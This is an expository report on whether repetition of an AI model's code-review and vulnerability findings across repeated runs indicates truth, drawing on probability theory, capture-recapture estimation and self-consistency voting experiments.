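# Repetition across runs as evidence that an AI model's findings are true

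## What it means for a finding to recur

An AI model that reviews code, looks for security holes or audits another model produces a list of claims about what is wrong. If the same model is given the same material and instructions again, the list will usually differ. Some claims come back every time, while others appear only once. Many users and tools treat recurrence as a sign of quality, keeping the claims that return and discarding the rest. This report examines how far the evidence supports that practice, which first requires deciding when two claims count as the same finding.

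### Why identical runs give different reports

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The drawn token is added to the text the model uses to compute its next probabilities, so one different draw can change everything after it.

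The effect goes further in an agent, a model running in a loop with tools such as a file search, because some of the model's output is commands. A different word early in a run can change what the agent searches for and which files it opens, and it is unlikely to report a flaw in a file it never opened.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 bug-fixing tasks, repeating each setup ten times, and looked for the first token at which two runs on the same task differed. That token usually came within the first 1% of the text. In one pair, working on the web framework Django, both runs wrote the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code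 and fixed the problem. Both ran at temperature zero, where choosing each token should in theory involve no chance, but rounding and the way servers batch requests can still cause differences. These agents were repairing known bugs, with tests to check the result. Runs probably have more ways to diverge in an open-ended search for flaws.

A model's findings vary between runs partly because it reads different files, but they also vary when it examines the same code. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a scanner that picks out suspicious spots in code by fixed rules and then has a model judge each one. Its developers scanned the Python image library Pillow ten times, and the scanner gave the model the same 8,115 spots each time. Each run reported between 125 and 147 flaws, but together the runs reported 243 different ones, of which only 56 appeared in all ten. Nearly all of these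 differences (97.6%) arose because the model judged a spot buggy in one run and harmless in another.

In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe learning of the problem from two customers who had rescanned unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. They explain the differences with a bound. If a run contains *L* randomly drawn decisions, and none of them repeats with a probability above *κ*, then two runs agree on every decision with a probability of at most *κ* to the power *L*. In a hypothetical case where each decision repeats 99% of the time, two runs have at most a 13% chance of being identical with 200 decisions, and less than 1% with 500.

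The bound applies to the whole path of a run, but a finding can recur even when the paths differ. Two agents can open files in a different order and still notice the same flaw. Noumi and colleagues point out that two reports can be similar even when the paths behind them have almost nothing in common. We therefore have to measure how often findings recur.

### Counting findings across runs

A *run* is one complete attempt by a model or agent at the same task, made without access to the output of any other run. A *finding* is a specific claim in a report, such as "this line allows SQL injection" (a flaw that lets an attacker insert database commands into ordinary input).

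Suppose a model audits a small file-sharing website five times. Suppose also that we know the site has five real problems, although in practice we would almost never know this. Together, the runs produced six findings, but one of the real problems is missing from every run. In this invented table, the numbers under each run are the lines of code its report cited, and a dash means the run did not report the problem.

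| Finding | Real? | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Recurrence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search box allows SQL injection | yes | 40 | 40 | 52 | 40 | 52 | 5/5 |
| Login page allows unlimited password guesses | no | 71 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 5/5 |
| Download page can return any file on the server | yes | 88 | – | 88 | – | 95 | 3/5 |
| Clean-up job crashes on a blank settings file | yes | – | 110 | – | 110 | – | 2/5 |
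| Any user can delete another user's files | yes | – | – | – | 130 | – | 1/5 |
| Visitors can delete files without logging in | no | – | 130 | – | – | – | 1/5 |

The *recurrence rate* is the share of runs in which a finding appears. The *union* is every distinct finding from any run, which here means all six findings. A *one-off finding* appears in exactly one run, as each of the two claims about deleting files does. A *voting filter* keeps only findings that appear in at least a set number of runs.

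Two measures compare a list of findings with a *reference set*, the list of known problems. *Precision* is the share of reported findings that are true, and *recall* is the share of true problems that the report contains. Run 1 has three findings, two of them real, so its precision is 67% and its recall is 40% (two of five). The union has the same precision and a recall of 80%. Keeping only findings that appear in two runs leaves four, three of them real. Compared with the union, this raises precision to 75% and lowers recall to 60%.

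The filter has worked as its users hope so far, but requiring findings to appear in all five runs leaves only two, one of them false. Precision drops to 50% and recall to 20%. The false finding is the login claim. Suppose the model makes it in every run because it always misses a shared component elsewhere on the site that limits password guesses. This is a *systematic error*, a mistake that recurs because its cause is the same in each run, so no amount of voting will remove it. The table is invented and isn't evidence about real models, but it shows that a stricter vote can raise or lower precision, depending on why findings recur.

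### When two reports count as one finding

Somebody has already sorted the reports in the table by their cause. Software that compares real runs has only free text and approximate line numbers, so it needs a *matching rule* to decide whether findings from two runs are the same. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models as code reviewers, calls this the central challenge of such evaluations.

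Both errors appear in the table. The search box has one flaw, but some reports cite line 40, where the program builds the database command, and others cite line 52, where it sends the command. Two reports cite line 130 but make different claims about it. One says that the program never checks who owns a file. The other says that it never checks for a login, which is false, because the site rejects logged-out users before their requests reach that line.

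The count can be repeated under two rules. The strict rule requires two reports to give the same cause and the same line, while the loose rule accepts any two reports about the same function of the program.

| Matching rule | Distinct findings | In all five runs | One-off findings | Kept by a two-run filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cause (the table above) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Strict: same cause, same line | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
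| Loose: same function, any cause | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The model's reports are unchanged, but under the strict rule the search flaw splits into two findings, with rates of 3/5 and 2/5. The download flaw also splits, which creates a new finding that appears in only one run. The only claim that still appears in all five runs is the false one about the login page. A tool that kept only findings seen in at least three runs would now discard the download flaw entirely.

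The loose rule leaves no one-off findings, because it merges the two claims about deleting files into a single record with a rate of 2/5. It therefore counts a true claim and a false one as agreement. A filter that requires a finding to appear in at least two runs keeps the record, and the developer who opens it may read either description.

Measures of overlap between runs change just as easily with the rule for matching findings. A common measure, which Noumi and colleagues recommend, divides the number of findings that two runs share by the number of distinct findings in the two runs combined. If findings match whenever they report the same problem, runs 1 and 5 share all three of their findings, and their overlap is 1. Under the strict rule, they share only the login claim out of five distinct findings, and their overlap is 0.2.

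This difficulty is older than AI reviewers. GitHub's *SARIF support*, a documentation page for the outputs of conventional scanners, explains that the site matches alerts across runs by computed fingerprints, and that a change in how a tool writes the file path is enough to close the old alert and open a new one for the same problem. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites a comparison of three tools that track such warnings between versions of a program. One tool, which compared the text of lines, recognised 75% of the pairs that were the same defect and 93.3% of the cases where the defect had gone. Another, which compared control flow, recognised every same-defect pair but did worst on the cases where the defect had gone. No tool was best at both, which is the same trade-off as between the strict and the loose rule.

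A more principled rule counts two findings as the same if fixing the root cause of one would also fix the other. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, a benchmark for finding bugs across whole code repositories, had a model apply this test to pairs of reports. On pairs that experts had labelled, the model made very few errors, all of them on three pairs where people could reasonably disagree about whether one fix would do for both. The rule is harder to use for grouping, however, because two findings can match a third without matching each other. "The search box pastes raw input into a database command" matches "the site builds all its database commands by pasting in raw input", since fixing the broad complaint fixes the narrow one. The broad complaint also matches a similar report about the profile page. But the search box and the profile page need separate repairs, and software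 that groups findings by following chains of matches will put both in one record.

Paina and colleagues grouped 27,737 findings from ten runs of one model into 7,472 distinct ones. A published recurrence rate therefore depends on the matching rule as well as the model. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) says that the percentages from its own repeated scans would be different if findings were identified another way.

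### Stable, true, exploitable, important

Even a perfect matching rule would establish only whether a finding is *stable*, meaning that it recurs. People who use recurrence as a filter generally want to know whether the finding is true, whether an attacker could exploit it, or whether it is worth anyone's time. An exploitable finding must be true, but otherwise a finding can have one of these properties without another.

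Tal and colleagues, who work for the security company Snyk, report a false finding and a probably true one that recurred equally often. They ran five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models five times each on small test programs. In one program, a function receives text that looks like a database command, writes it to a log and returns an empty list. All 25 runs reported SQL injection, although there is no database to inject into. In another program, all 25 runs reported SQL injection in a function that pastes an identifier straight into a real database command. This is probably a genuine flaw, which Snyk's own scanner had missed. Because that scanner supplied the reference set, both findings counted as unmatched.

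True findings also often fail to recur. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 95 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, with four identical passes for each. When a model found a vulnerability at all, it missed it in at least one of the four passes 62% of the time. The models were given the vulnerable files, so they did not miss vulnerabilities by searching in the wrong place. The study left findings that matched none of the 95 unclassified rather than calling them false, because a list of known vulnerabilities cannot show that an unlisted one does not exist.

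Whether a real bug is exploitable depends on who can reach it. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) class a crash as a security flaw if an attacker's input can trigger it, and as an ordinary bug if the trigger is a malformed internal settings file. (The clean-up job in the invented table is an ordinary bug.) Across repeated scans of one production codebase, they confirmed 265 security flaws and 511 ordinary defects, so about two thirds of the true findings were not security problems. A finding can also lack a demonstration because nobody has tried to make one. For its scans of 14 other projects, *The History Is the Detector* lists 1,099 findings that failed closer examination separately from 808 that never got a practical test.

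Importance is the hardest of the four to determine, because it depends on what the people responsible for the code care about. Maintainers told Galea Curmi and Wilde that the models usually overstated the severity of their findings, and maintainers sometimes know of a risk and accept it. Paina and colleagues tried to measure importance by what maintainers fix. They took 20 repositories as they stood in January 2025 and collected the 2,457 existing bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Measured against that list, no model they ran on all 20 repositories reached a precision above 8.1%. But a panel of models, spot-checked by a human grader, accepted about 85% of a sample of the same findings as real bugs. The measured precision therefore depends heavily on whether the reference set is bugs somebody fixed or bugs that exist. Paina and colleagues estimate that at the maintainers'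 present pace, more than two thirds of the valid findings would still be unfixed after a decade. Some of those may matter a good deal, since maintainers cannot fix what they have not noticed, but it would be odd if most of them did.

A voting filter selects findings only by their stability across runs, so it can make two errors. It can keep a repeated falsehood, like the login claim, which wastes reviewers' time and looks confirmed because it was repeated. It can also discard a rare truth, like the flaw that lets any user delete another user's files, which one run in five reported. Requiring a finding to appear in more runs makes the second error more likely, and it reduces the first only to the extent that false findings fail to recur. Filtering is therefore justified only if true findings recur more often than false ones, and by enough to justify losing the true ones that the filter discards.

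## What probability theory says about repetition as evidence

Repetition is evidence of truth if true findings recur more often than false ones, and probability theory gives the strength of that evidence. But a small group of claims that don't follow the general pattern can completely change the result.

### The likelihood ratio of a repeated finding

Suppose a model could make 1,000 different claims about a program, 200 of them true. Each run reports each true claim with probability 0.6 and each false one with probability 0.2. The calculation assumes that a true claim recurs more often than a false one, as it does here, and that the runs are independent. Independence means that once we know whether a claim is true, learning that one run reported it doesn't change the chance that the next run will.

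For a claim with probability *p* per run, the chance that exactly *j* of *n* runs report it is

C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* runs out of *n*. To get the chance of at least *k* reports, we add up this expression for every *j* from *k* to *n*. With five runs and a filter that requires three reports, the sums are:

- for a true claim, 0.3456 + 0.2592 + 0.0778 = 0.6826
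- for a false claim, 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 = 0.0579

Dividing the first by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is about 11.8. This means a true claim is about 11.8 times as likely as a false one to pass the filter. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the starting odds by this ratio. Before the runs, the odds that a claim was true were 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. For a claim that passes the filter, the odds become 11.8 to 4, so the chance that it is true rises from 20% to about 75%.

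The filter keeps about 137 true claims and 46 false ones. Accepting every claim that at least one of the five runs reported would give 198 true claims and 538 false ones, a precision of 27%. The filter nearly triples that precision but discards 61 true claims.

We can also ask about a finding that appears in exactly *k* runs. If *t* is the probability per run for a true claim and *f* the probability for a false one, the likelihood ratio is

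(*t*/*f*)ᵏ × ((1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here each run that reports the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 3, and each run that omits it halves them. Five reports in five runs give a ratio of 243, while one report in five gives 3/16, which counts against the claim. If *t* and *f* were equal, every ratio would be 1, and repetition would not be evidence for or against the claim.

### False findings that recur for a reason

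The example gives every false claim the same probability of recurring. If a tenth of them, 80 claims, were instead systematic errors that recur with probability 0.95, like the false claim about the login page in the invented audit, the other 720 would still recur with probability 0.2. The filter would keep the same 137 true claims, along with nearly all of the systematic errors and 42 of the other false claims. The likelihood ratio would drop from 11.8 to 4.5, and the chance that a kept claim is true would drop from 75% to about 53%.

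The damage is concentrated among the findings that recur most:

| Runs that report the finding | Ratio without systematic errors | Chance it is true | Ratio with systematic errors | Chance it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 1 of 5 | 0.19 | 4% | 0.21 | 5% |
| exactly 2 of 5 | 1.1 | 22% | 1.2 | 24% |
| exactly 3 of 5 | 6.8 | 63% | 7.2 | 64% |
| exactly 4 of 5 | 40.5 | 91% | 9.9 | 71% |
| all 5 | 243 | 98% | 1.0 | 20% |

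About 16 true claims and 62 false ones appear in all five runs. That is the same proportion as among all the claims the model could make, so appearing in all five runs is no evidence that a claim is true. Appearing in exactly four is much better evidence.

More runs help only up to a point. If the filter keeps whatever a majority of runs report, then with enough runs it will keep all 200 true claims and reject the 720 ordinary false ones, but it will also keep the 80 systematic errors. Precision can't rise above 200 out of 280, or 71%.

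Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out the same effect for police line-ups. In their model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But in 1% of line-ups something biases the procedure (perhaps the suspect looks conspicuous), and witnesses then pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If the odds of guilt start out even, the probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues cite a rule of ancient Jewish law that fits this result, under which the Sanhedrin, the high court, acquitted any defendant whom all its judges voted to condemn.

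Their example from computing is closer to a repeated scan. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so *k* repetitions should reduce the risk to 4⁻ᵏ. But a memory fault can alter the test program itself, and then every repetition gives the same wrong answer. If *q* is the probability of such a fault, the risk after *k* repetitions is 4⁻ᵏ × (1 − *q*) + *q*. This never falls below *q*, because repetition reduces only the part of the risk that varies from one repetition to the next. Gunn and colleagues put *q* at about 2.6 in 10 trillion for a machine that restarts monthly, which is far more than the 2⁻¹²⁸ that cryptographers aim for.

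They suggest that where such failures are possible, a decision rule may need an upper threshold as well as a lower one, so that it rejects evidence that agrees too well. This would probably be a bad idea for code review. The calculation above gave every true claim a probability of 0.6 of being reported in each run, but real programs also contain obvious bugs that a competent model will report nearly every time. If 60 of the 200 true claims had a probability of 0.95 instead, a finding in all five runs would have a 48% chance of being true, up from 20%, and an upper threshold would reject those obvious bugs. The value of unanimity therefore depends on the ratio of obvious truths to systematic errors, which has to come from experiments, such as those that measure how often models agree on a wrong answer.

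### True findings that runs rarely report

Some true claims are hard to find. If a run reports a particular flaw with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one of five runs reports it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The chance that three or more do is about 0.1%, so a filter that requires three reports will almost never keep this flaw.

More runs make the flaw easier to find but don't help it pass a filter that requires a fixed share of runs. After 59 runs, there is a 95% chance that at least one has reported it. But its recurrence rate will settle near 5%, so a filter that requires reports from three in every five runs becomes more likely to reject it as runs accumulate. A filter that requires only three reports in total would accept it after 60 runs on average, but by then most of the false claims in the example would also have passed.

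Suppose half of the 200 true claims are of this hard kind and there are no systematic errors. The three-report filter keeps 68 of the 100 easier claims and almost none of the hard ones. Precision falls from 75% to 60%, because the same 46 false claims still pass. The one-off findings now include about 28 true claims, 20 of them hard, and 328 false claims.

A one-off finding in this example therefore has only an 8% chance of being true, but a user who discards all one-off findings loses most of the hard flaws that the runs found. Whether to check 356 claims to find the 28 true ones depends on how much work a check takes and how much harm a missed flaw does, and a user can't learn either from recurrence.

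### Condorcet's jury theorem

A theorem supports the idea that agreement points to truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces it to the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. The theorem concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

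If the votes are independent and each has the same probability of being right, the share of correct votes settles near that probability as the number of voters grows. If the probability is above one half, the majority is almost certainly right when there are enough voters. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time with five voters, about 85% with 25, and about 98% with 101.

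A voting filter treats each run as a vote on whether a particular flaw exists. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this only if each run is more likely than not to answer that question correctly. If the probability is below one half, adding runs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. When a run reports a real flaw only 5% of the time, each run is wrong 95% of the time and a majority of five is wrong 99.9% of the time. A model may be right about most code and still miss the flaws that are hardest to see in most runs.

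Unlike jurors, runs also don't always give a verdict. When a run omits a flaw, the model may have judged the code safe or may never have opened the file. The Pillow scanner described in *The History Is the Detector* gives the model the same list of suspicious spots each time, so its runs usually do give a verdict on each one. In an open-ended review, a filter that counts silence as a vote against a finding will often include runs in which the model never examined the relevant code.

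The independence condition causes the most trouble, because runs that can't see each other's output can still have causes in common. The encyclopedia calls it a "tempting mistake" to infer that votes are independent because they don't influence one another. Jurors hear the same witnesses, and runs of one model share the code, the instructions and everything the model learned in training, so a misleading comment in the code may mislead every run. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that the common cause of jurors' votes is often a shared body of evidence, not the truth itself. Adding jurors can then establish what people tend to conclude from that evidence, but the evidence may still be misleading.

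If the shared causes are held fixed, with one program, one model and one set of instructions, separate runs may well be close to independent. But then the other condition tends to fail, because voters must be right more often than wrong in every situation, including misleading ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore describes a weaker theorem, which requires only that favourable situations be at least as common as equally unfavourable ones. Larger groups still do better under this theorem, but their reliability approaches a limit equal to the probability that the situation favours the truth plus half the probability that it favours neither answer.

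For instance, suppose a run is right 70% of the time on four fifths of questions and 30% of the time on the rest, so that it is right on 62% overall:

| Size of vote | Majority right if the votes were independent at 62% | Majority right with the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 5 | 72% | 70% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |

With five runs, the two cases are almost indistinguishable. With 101 runs, a user who assumed independence would expect the majority to be wrong on fewer than one question in a hundred, but it would actually be wrong on one in five.

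### When detection probability varies

In one model of dependence between voters, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. Runs of the same AI model have no opinion leader to copy, so it is more natural to assume that each finding has its own unknown probability of being detected, and that each run detects it independently with that probability. If one run reports a finding, that suggests that the finding's detection probability is high and that the next run will probably report it too.

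The *beta-binomial model* makes this precise in two steps. First, it draws a detection probability for each finding from a beta distribution, which belongs to a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Then each run reports the finding with that probability, as in an ordinary binomial calculation. Two numbers describe the beta distribution: its mean, *μ*, and its *concentration parameter*, *c*, which measures how tightly the probabilities cluster around the mean. In the usual notation, the distribution's parameters are *cμ* and *c*(1 − *μ*).

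When *c* is very large, every finding has nearly the same probability and the model reduces to the binomial one. When *c* is close to zero, nearly every finding has a probability close to 0 or 1, so runs either all report it or all omit it. The correlation between two runs across findings is 1/(*c* + 1), or one third when *c* = 2. With that *c* and a mean probability of 0.6, five runs all report a finding 26% of the time, compared with 8% under the binomial model, and all miss it 10% of the time, compared with 1%.

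This changes the value of a vote even if the average rates stay the same. Suppose the means are 0.6 for true claims and 0.2 for false ones, as in the first example, but both rates vary with *c* = 2. The likelihood ratio for three or more reports then falls from 11.8 to 4.0, and the chance of truth from 75% to 50%. For a finding in all five runs, the ratio falls from 243 to about 9, and the chance of truth from 98% to 70%. Unanimity is still the best evidence in this case, but it is much weaker than under the binomial calculation.

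Simecek and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their repeated scans for known vulnerabilities. They let the average detection probability depend on the strength of the scanner and the difficulty of the vulnerability, with a concentration parameter for the remaining variation, and this fitted clearly better than a binomial version. (Their description of the parameter has its direction reversed: a small value means that repeated passes agree more than independent draws would, not less.)

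We can fit a beta-binomial model to how often each finding recurs without knowing which findings are true. The fit measures how much recurrence varies between findings, but it can't show whether the frequent ones are more often true. To learn that, we would need to fit true and false findings separately, so someone would first have to sort them. A smooth beta curve can also miss a small group of systematic errors whose probability of recurring is near 1. The model may therefore fit the overall pattern of recurrence well and still lead us to overrate findings that appear in every run.

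### Estimating what every run missed

Recurrence can also help estimate how many findings no run has reported yet. The method comes from counting wild animals, where researchers trap some animals, mark and release them, then trap again and see how many of the second catch have marks. Similarly, if one code reviewer finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 in common, the second found half of the flaws the first one found. If the reviewers worked independently and all flaws were equally easy to find, the second presumably found about half of all the flaws, so there are about 30. Together the reviewers found 25, which leaves about five.

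For more than two runs, a common method is the Chao2 formula. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, recount that Anne Chao derived it in 1987 to estimate the size of animal populations from repeated trapping. Robert Colwell and Jonathan Coddington applied it to numbers of species in 1994 and gave it its name. In terms of runs and findings, the estimated total is

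*D* + ((*m* − 1)/*m*) × *Q*₁² / (2*Q*₂)

where *D* is the number of distinct findings, *m* the number of runs, *Q*₁ the number of findings seen in exactly one run and *Q*₂ the number seen in exactly two. (A variant covers the case where *Q*₂ is zero.) Findings that recur often enter only through *D*, since they carry almost no information about what the runs have missed.

The invented audit had five runs and six distinct findings, two of them seen once and one seen twice. The formula gives 6 + (4/5) × 4/2, or 7.6, so it estimates that 1.6 findings remain unseen. We can reach the same number by a route that shows why it works:

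1. The number of new findings to expect from one more run is about *Q*₁/*m*, which here is 2/5, or 0.4. Each run so far has contributed that many findings, on average, that no other run made.
2. The average detection probability of the one-off findings is about 2*Q*₂/((*m* − 1)*Q*₁), which here is 2/8, or 0.25.
3. Findings that nobody has seen are probably no easier to detect than those seen once. If the unseen findings together yield 0.4 new findings per run, and each has a probability of at most 0.25, there must be at least 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 of them.

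The third step makes the result a lower bound. The estimate is nearly unbiased if the unseen findings are about as easy to detect as those found in only one run, and too low if they are harder to detect. A flaw that the model can never recognise has a detection probability of zero, so it never appears in the counts, however many runs there are.

Software engineers tried capture-recapture methods on human reviewers long before language models. They estimated how many faults the inspectors had left in a document to decide whether it needed another inspection. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004), Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues date the introduction of these methods to 1992. Most of the evaluations they reviewed recommended a model in which some faults are easier to find than others, combined with an estimation method called the jackknife. Briand, El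 Emam and colleagues recommended the same combination after their own analysis.

Capture-recapture estimates of software defects tended to be too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attributed this to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet, and proposed a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no capture-recapture model was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. Repeated runs of one AI model may well produce worse estimates, since human inspectors at least differ in their training and blind spots.

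False findings push the estimate up instead, because Chao2 counts everything the runs can report, whether true or false. In the audit it gave a total of 7.6, although the site has only five real problems. Removing the two false claims first gives 4.4, which is a reasonable lower bound for five. But we can only do this if we already know which claims are false.

Each systematic error raises the estimate by one, because it adds to *D*. A false claim that appears once raises it by more, because it also adds to *Q*₁, which the formula squares. Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2016), in *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, measured this effect with a related formula that also relies on items seen once. They simulated workers who looked for 100 duplicates among 1,000 pairs of records. When the workers missed some duplicates but raised no false alarms, they found 83 and the formula estimated a total of 99.6.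 When they also wrongly flagged 1% of the pairs that were not duplicates, the estimate rose to about 131. An item seen once is the best available sign both that more errors remain and that the item itself is a false alarm.

Chung and colleagues instead propose estimating how many majority verdicts will change as more workers vote. This estimate was much more stable in their tests, but it assumes that the majority eventually gets every item right. This is Condorcet's conclusion, which does not hold when errors are systematic. For a scan of real code, it is safer to interpret the estimate as the number of findings the scanner could report. *The History Is the Detector* interprets its Chao2 estimate for Pillow, about 302 locations, this way and distinguishes it from the number of vulnerabilities.

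The matching rule also affects the estimate, because it determines which findings count as seen once or twice. *Richness estimation with species identity error* (2020) analyses the same problem in field surveys, where Chao2 becomes inaccurate if surveyors mistake one species for another. For the invented audit, matching by cause gave an estimate of 7.6 findings. The strict rule, which also requires the same line number, gives 9.2. The loose rule leaves no one-off findings, so the estimate equals the five findings already seen and implies that the runs missed nothing. A voting filter has the same effect, because removing every finding that appeared in only one run makes *Q*₁ zero, and the estimate can then no longer indicate that anything is missing.

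## Experiments on questions with one right answer

Only experiments can show how often true and false claims recur. The simplest use exam questions, because each has a known answer and the matching rule only has to compare two numbers or two letters. Researchers ask a language model the same question many times and count how often the most common answer is right. Each answer is called a *sample* and corresponds to a run in code review.

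### Voting on the final answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. *Self-consistency* has three steps:

1. Prompt the model with worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers (*chain-of-thought* prompting).
2. Draw many samples, with enough randomness that the reasoning differs between them.
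3. Ignore the reasoning and return the most common final answer.

One question in these experiments describes a 60-mile bike trip with two stops, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and asks how far apart the stops are. When Google's PaLM model always chose the most likely next token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two of its random samples reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

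With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. It raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. The gains were smaller on common-sense questions. For example, PaLM's accuracy rose from 75.3% to 81.6% on one set and from 79.0% to 80.7% on another. Most of the improvement came from the first five or ten samples.

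To explain this, Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to end in the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to end in different answers. Suppose a model gets a question right in 30% of samples and spreads the other 70% evenly over ten wrong answers. Out of 40 samples, about 12 will give the right answer and about three will give each wrong one. The vote will nearly always be right, although any single sample is probably wrong. But if 40% of all samples gave the same wrong answer, that answer would get about 16 votes and usually win, and drawing more samples would make it more likely to win. So when there are many possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than the most common wrong one, rather than reach the majority that Condorcet's theorem requires.

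"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" reports that on GSM8K the share of samples that gave the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and suggests using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. Code tools that rank findings by recurrence also use agreement to judge how likely a finding is to be right. This use needs stronger evidence than using a vote to choose an answer, because voting can improve average accuracy even if the size of the majority is a poor guide to which answers are right.

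### Wrong answers that coincide

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured whether mistakes scatter with reasoning switched on and off. In most comparisons of reasoning models with other models, the models also differ in size and training data, so the effect of reasoning is hard to isolate. Alibaba's Qwen3 models avoid this problem because one setting makes the same model either write a long chain of reasoning or answer without one. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, along with four other models, on 1,171 questions from five tests. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode tested, for a total of 74,944 answers.

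The measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, are identical. If eight samples include five wrong answers, of which four say 12 and one says 15, there are 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs of wrong answers and 4 × 3 = 12 of them match, so the probability is 0.6. Averaged over the questions with at least two wrong answers, it came out as follows:

| Test | Small model, reasoning off | Small model, reasoning on | Large model, reasoning off | Large model, reasoning on |
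|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition maths) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects, ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning made wrong answers coincide more often in all ten comparisons. If reasoning made no difference, that would happen about once in a thousand times. However, four of the ten individual differences have confidence intervals that include zero. Even without reasoning, wrong answers on the multiple-choice tests often coincided. On GPQA Diamond, random choices among the three wrong options would coincide a third of the time, but the models' wrong answers coincided more than 60% of the time for both model sizes.

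Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions where both modes had at least two errors, to check whether question difficulty explained the difference. Reasoning might leave only the hardest questions wrong, and hard questions might attract the same mistakes in either mode. On MATH-500, the small model made at least two errors on 117 questions without reasoning and on only 25 with it. One of the ten comparisons had too few questions where both modes met this threshold. The other nine all showed a difference in the same direction as before, and the typical difference was nearly as large.

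Reasoning also makes errors rarer. It cut the average share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%. These two effects roughly cancel out in the overall benefit of voting. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors for both the reasoning and the non-reasoning models. A user of a reasoning model therefore sees fewer wrong answers, but can detect a smaller share of them from disagreement between samples.

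### Questions that voting makes worse

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how voting affects accuracy on individual questions. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond at least 64 times. The questions cover graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, and their wrong options are designed to be plausible. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a single sample with that of a vote among 64. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but it raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

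Both results can be true because the losses are smaller than the gains. If a model gives the right answer in 20% of samples and one wrong answer in 60%, a vote over many samples lowers accuracy on that question from 20% to nearly zero, a loss of 20 points. If the right answer has 40% and no other has more than 25%, the vote raises accuracy to nearly 100%, a gain of 60 points. With three questions of the first kind for each of the second, average accuracy would be unchanged even though accuracy fell on three quarters of the questions. The largest effects that Bahuguna measured, a loss of 47 points and a gain of 70, fit this pattern. The finding that voting hurts most questions therefore matters less to someone who cares about the total score than to someone who has to decide whether to trust one particular answer.

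For that decision, agreement gave little help:

| Share of samples behind the winning answer | Qwen: winner is right | Llama: winner is right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 34% | 30% |
| 50% to 75% | 28% | 33% |
| 75% or more | 53% | 29% |

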